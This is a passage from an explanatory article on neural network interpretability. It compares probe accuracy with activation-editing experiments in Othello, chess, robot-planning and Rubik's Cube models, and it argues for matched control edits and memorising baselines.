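Step 4 is necessary because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which the edit does not change. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour. Repeating the edit in later layers prevented this. Editing five layers, starting with the fourth, worked best.

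In 2023, Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors, counting illegal moves in the top N and legal moves missing from it.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
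|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, nonlinear probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, nonlinear probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, linear probe | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, linear probe | 2.73 | 0.02 |

When N moves are legal, the network predicts N moves, so each illegal move it includes also leaves out a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6 per cent of the edited positions had any error.

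The predictions for unreachable boards are the best evidence against memorisation. They were almost always correct, even though no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards and so no memorised game could have supplied the answer.

Nanda and colleagues also ran the edit on 1,000 positions from late in the game, where the network often works out the correct legal moves before it works out the whole board. The average was still only 0.112 errors, so the network uses the board even there, though it may also have quicker ways to find legal moves.

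The comparison without an edit shows how many errors to expect if the edit has no effect on the network's predictions, but not how many to expect from an equally large push in another direction. This gap matters less for Othello than it would elsewhere, because an arbitrary push is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of one particular altered board.

Li and colleagues' saliency maps also suggest that the edits are specific. To make the maps, they edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a given move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal nearly always had the largest effects.

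### Edits to chess networks

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) got similar results for chess in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on move transcripts from 94 million online games, fitted linear probes for the piece on each square, and used the probes' directions to edit the network's representation of the board. 88 per cent of these edits succeeded, judged by the probability that the network then gave to legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are each rarely active, succeeded only 41 per cent of the time.

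The researchers scaled each edit to half the length of the normalised activation. Smaller edits had little or no effect, and edits more than ten times as large made the network produce nonsense. A control edit should therefore have the same length as the real one.

Another 2026 study, *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, used such a control to study absolute pins in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that evaluates moves without searching ahead. A piece is in an absolute pin if moving it would expose its own king to attack, which makes the move illegal. A linear probe detected these pins much better than baselines that used the raw board, an untrained network or random labels.

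The study then edited the activations along the difference between the average activations with and without a pin. This changed the network's estimate of the position's value, which it gives as one of a set of ranges. The usual interpretation would be that the network uses its representation of pins.

Two checks weakened that reading. The first used a placebo direction for a broader property, whether a king stands in line with a rook, bishop or queen. An edit of the same size along that direction had a larger effect than the pin edit, although the two directions were nearly at right angles. In the second check, the network's recommended move rarely changed, even though the value often moved to a different bucket.

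These results don't show that the network ignores pins. Being in line with a king matters for threats and checks as well as pins, so it could reasonably affect the value more. And in many positions the best move has nothing to do with the pinned piece. But a change in the value isn't specific enough to be evidence that the network uses the pin. A better test would be to predict which moves should become worse after the edit, like the predictions in the Othello experiments of which moves should become legal.

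The study had no memorising baseline. Adding one would have tested the probe score further but would not have revealed that the placebo edit had a larger effect.

### Similar probe scores, different performance

A network can also contain the right information in a form that the rest of the system uses badly. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, studied a system that plans a simulated robot's movements from images. The system predicts the activation that each candidate sequence of actions would lead to, then chooses the sequence whose predicted activation is closest to the activation for an image of the goal.

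On PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a block into place, the researchers compared versions of the system trained with different objectives. The R² of linear probes for the state and the actions varied by at most 0.03 between versions, but the success rate ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two entries, d and 10r, where d is the block's position and r is an irrelevant number that varies about as much as d. A linear probe can read d perfectly by ignoring the other entry. The planner can't ignore it, because the squared distance between two activations is

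(Δd)² + 100(Δr)²,

which depends almost entirely on r. The reverse predictivity of d would be only about 1 per cent.

Wang and colleagues measured how closely the planner's distances ranked random plans in the order of their true results in the simulator. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the original system. When they also trained the system to infer the action between two successive activations, the correlation rose to 0.42 and the success rate rose to 64.0 per cent. Adding a further objective, predicting actions that lead towards a goal, raised the success rate to 92.7 per cent, but the correlation barely changed, at 0.41. Better ranking of random plans therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

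The 43-point gap is also an extreme case, from systems trained for a single pass through the data with one training run per version. Under the same conditions, the original and final versions differed by only 2 points on a reaching task and 11 on a task with a cube. With ten passes, the final version beat the original system's published results on PushT by 2.7 points. The experiment shows that versions with nearly equal probe scores can differ greatly in performance, but not that they usually do.

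Probe accuracy predicted performance much better in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. For each cube size, they gave 41 models different amounts of practice at predicting the cube's state, then measured how much each model improved with reinforcement learning. The correlation between probe accuracy and improvement was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3. Excluding the models with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84.

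In a related experiment, models explicitly trained on the cube's state also responded better to edits. The researchers replaced the current state with one that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with it, so the edit had a clear right answer, as in Othello.

The two studies are compatible. Probe accuracy varied widely among the Rubik's Cube models but hardly at all among the planning systems, so it could predict little about which planning systems would succeed. The correlation in the Rubik's Cube study also doesn't show that a better representation caused the improvement, since extra practice could have raised both probe accuracy and the ability to learn from reinforcement.

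### Removing what the probe reads

Another common intervention removes the probe's direction instead of changing the property. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that editing a network to remove a property usually leaves the property readable, so the effect on the network's accuracy doesn't show whether it needed the property. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that it did, and no drop as evidence that it didn't.

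Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Removing the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The network's accuracy collapses if it also uses the first entry, but doesn't change if it uses the second. The result therefore depends on which copy the network uses, even though y is still available in both cases.

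Jiang tested this on small networks trained to track a state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. In 58 of 60 trained networks, a new probe fitted after removing one direction came within 0.02 of the accuracy measured before the removal. On a task about nested brackets, removing the direction reduced one type of network's accuracy by almost a third, although a new probe could still predict the nesting depth perfectly.

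A stronger test repeats the process. The researcher removes a direction, fits a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or a fixed limit is reached. Removing many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the result with the removal of equally many random directions. The measure was

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance),

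which is 0 if the removal has no effect and 1 if it reduces the network to guessing.

On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing the larger set reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. Networks that had seemed not to rely on the property therefore relied heavily on the directions that encoded it.

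The control was just as important on the bracket task. The property was still readable after the procedure had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, but removing 100 random dimensions reduced the networks' performance by between 31 and 64 per cent. Jiang therefore compared the networks after 32 removals, when removing random directions did much less damage to most of them.

This test removes only information that a linear probe can read, so the network could still use a nonlinear copy. After 23 directions were removed from one network, no linear probe could beat chance by more than about a point, but the network still solved the task as well as before. If removal does hurt performance, that shows only that the network needs the removed directions, which may also carry other information.

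A probe can score best at one layer while the network is most sensitive to edits at another. In Pythia-160M, which Jiang retrained on the bracket task, the probe did best at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. The chess study of pins also found that the probe and the edits had their largest effects at different layers. Researchers who edit only the layer with the best probe score may therefore miss the most sensitive one.

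The Othello edits largely avoid the problem of copies because they change the board instead of deleting it, and the network's predictions changed to match. If the predictions hadn't changed, the network might still have been using another copy of the board that the edits hadn't reached.

### Whether interventions can replace a memorising model

The argument for replacing the baseline comparison with an edit to the network's activations is that an edit tests more directly whether the network uses a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that a network uses a world model if its output can be computed from that model. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose position on a floor plan is enough to determine its next movement. If changing the position in the activations changes the movement accordingly, how well a probe would have scored on a memorising network may seem unimportant.

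*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses interventions to establish what information an activation carries. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one part of an activation holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies that part from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Many such successes would show what the part represents and that the network uses it.

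This argument is convincing for Othello-GPT because the rules specify exactly which moves should follow an edit, and the network gave the right ones even on boards that no game can reach. A memorising model would add little to the evidence that this network uses a board representation. It would still help to explain the probe score, for example by showing how much of the 99.6 per cent a probe could reach on a network whose training did not require it to track the board.

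The opposing view is that interventions need baselines just as probes do, because a flexible enough method can succeed on a network that lacks the ability being tested. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) demonstrates this for alignment maps, functions that match a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. With sufficiently complex maps, interventions agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm even in networks that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained network, which is a good reason to prefer simple edits.

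Li and colleagues' edits are less exposed to this problem than the alignment maps, even though their probe is nonlinear, because they fitted the probe to the contents of the board and not to the moves the network should predict after an edit. Nanda and colleagues' edits are even less exposed, because they only add a fixed direction.

Most networks have no rules that specify the right output after an edit, so controls matter more for them. The control edit should match the real one in length and in the number of dimensions it changes. Jiang also picks random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the real one, since removing a direction with little variation does little, whatever it represents. The pin study adds a direction for a related property, a harder test than a random direction because the network may well use that property too.

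The memorising model from the Othello protocol could be another control. A researcher would apply the same edits to the memoriser, its partner and the untrained network, and score all three against the legal moves on the edited board. The edits should work only on the partner, because the memoriser learned targets unrelated to the board. If the edits also made the memoriser predict those legal moves, the editing method would be producing the correct predictions.
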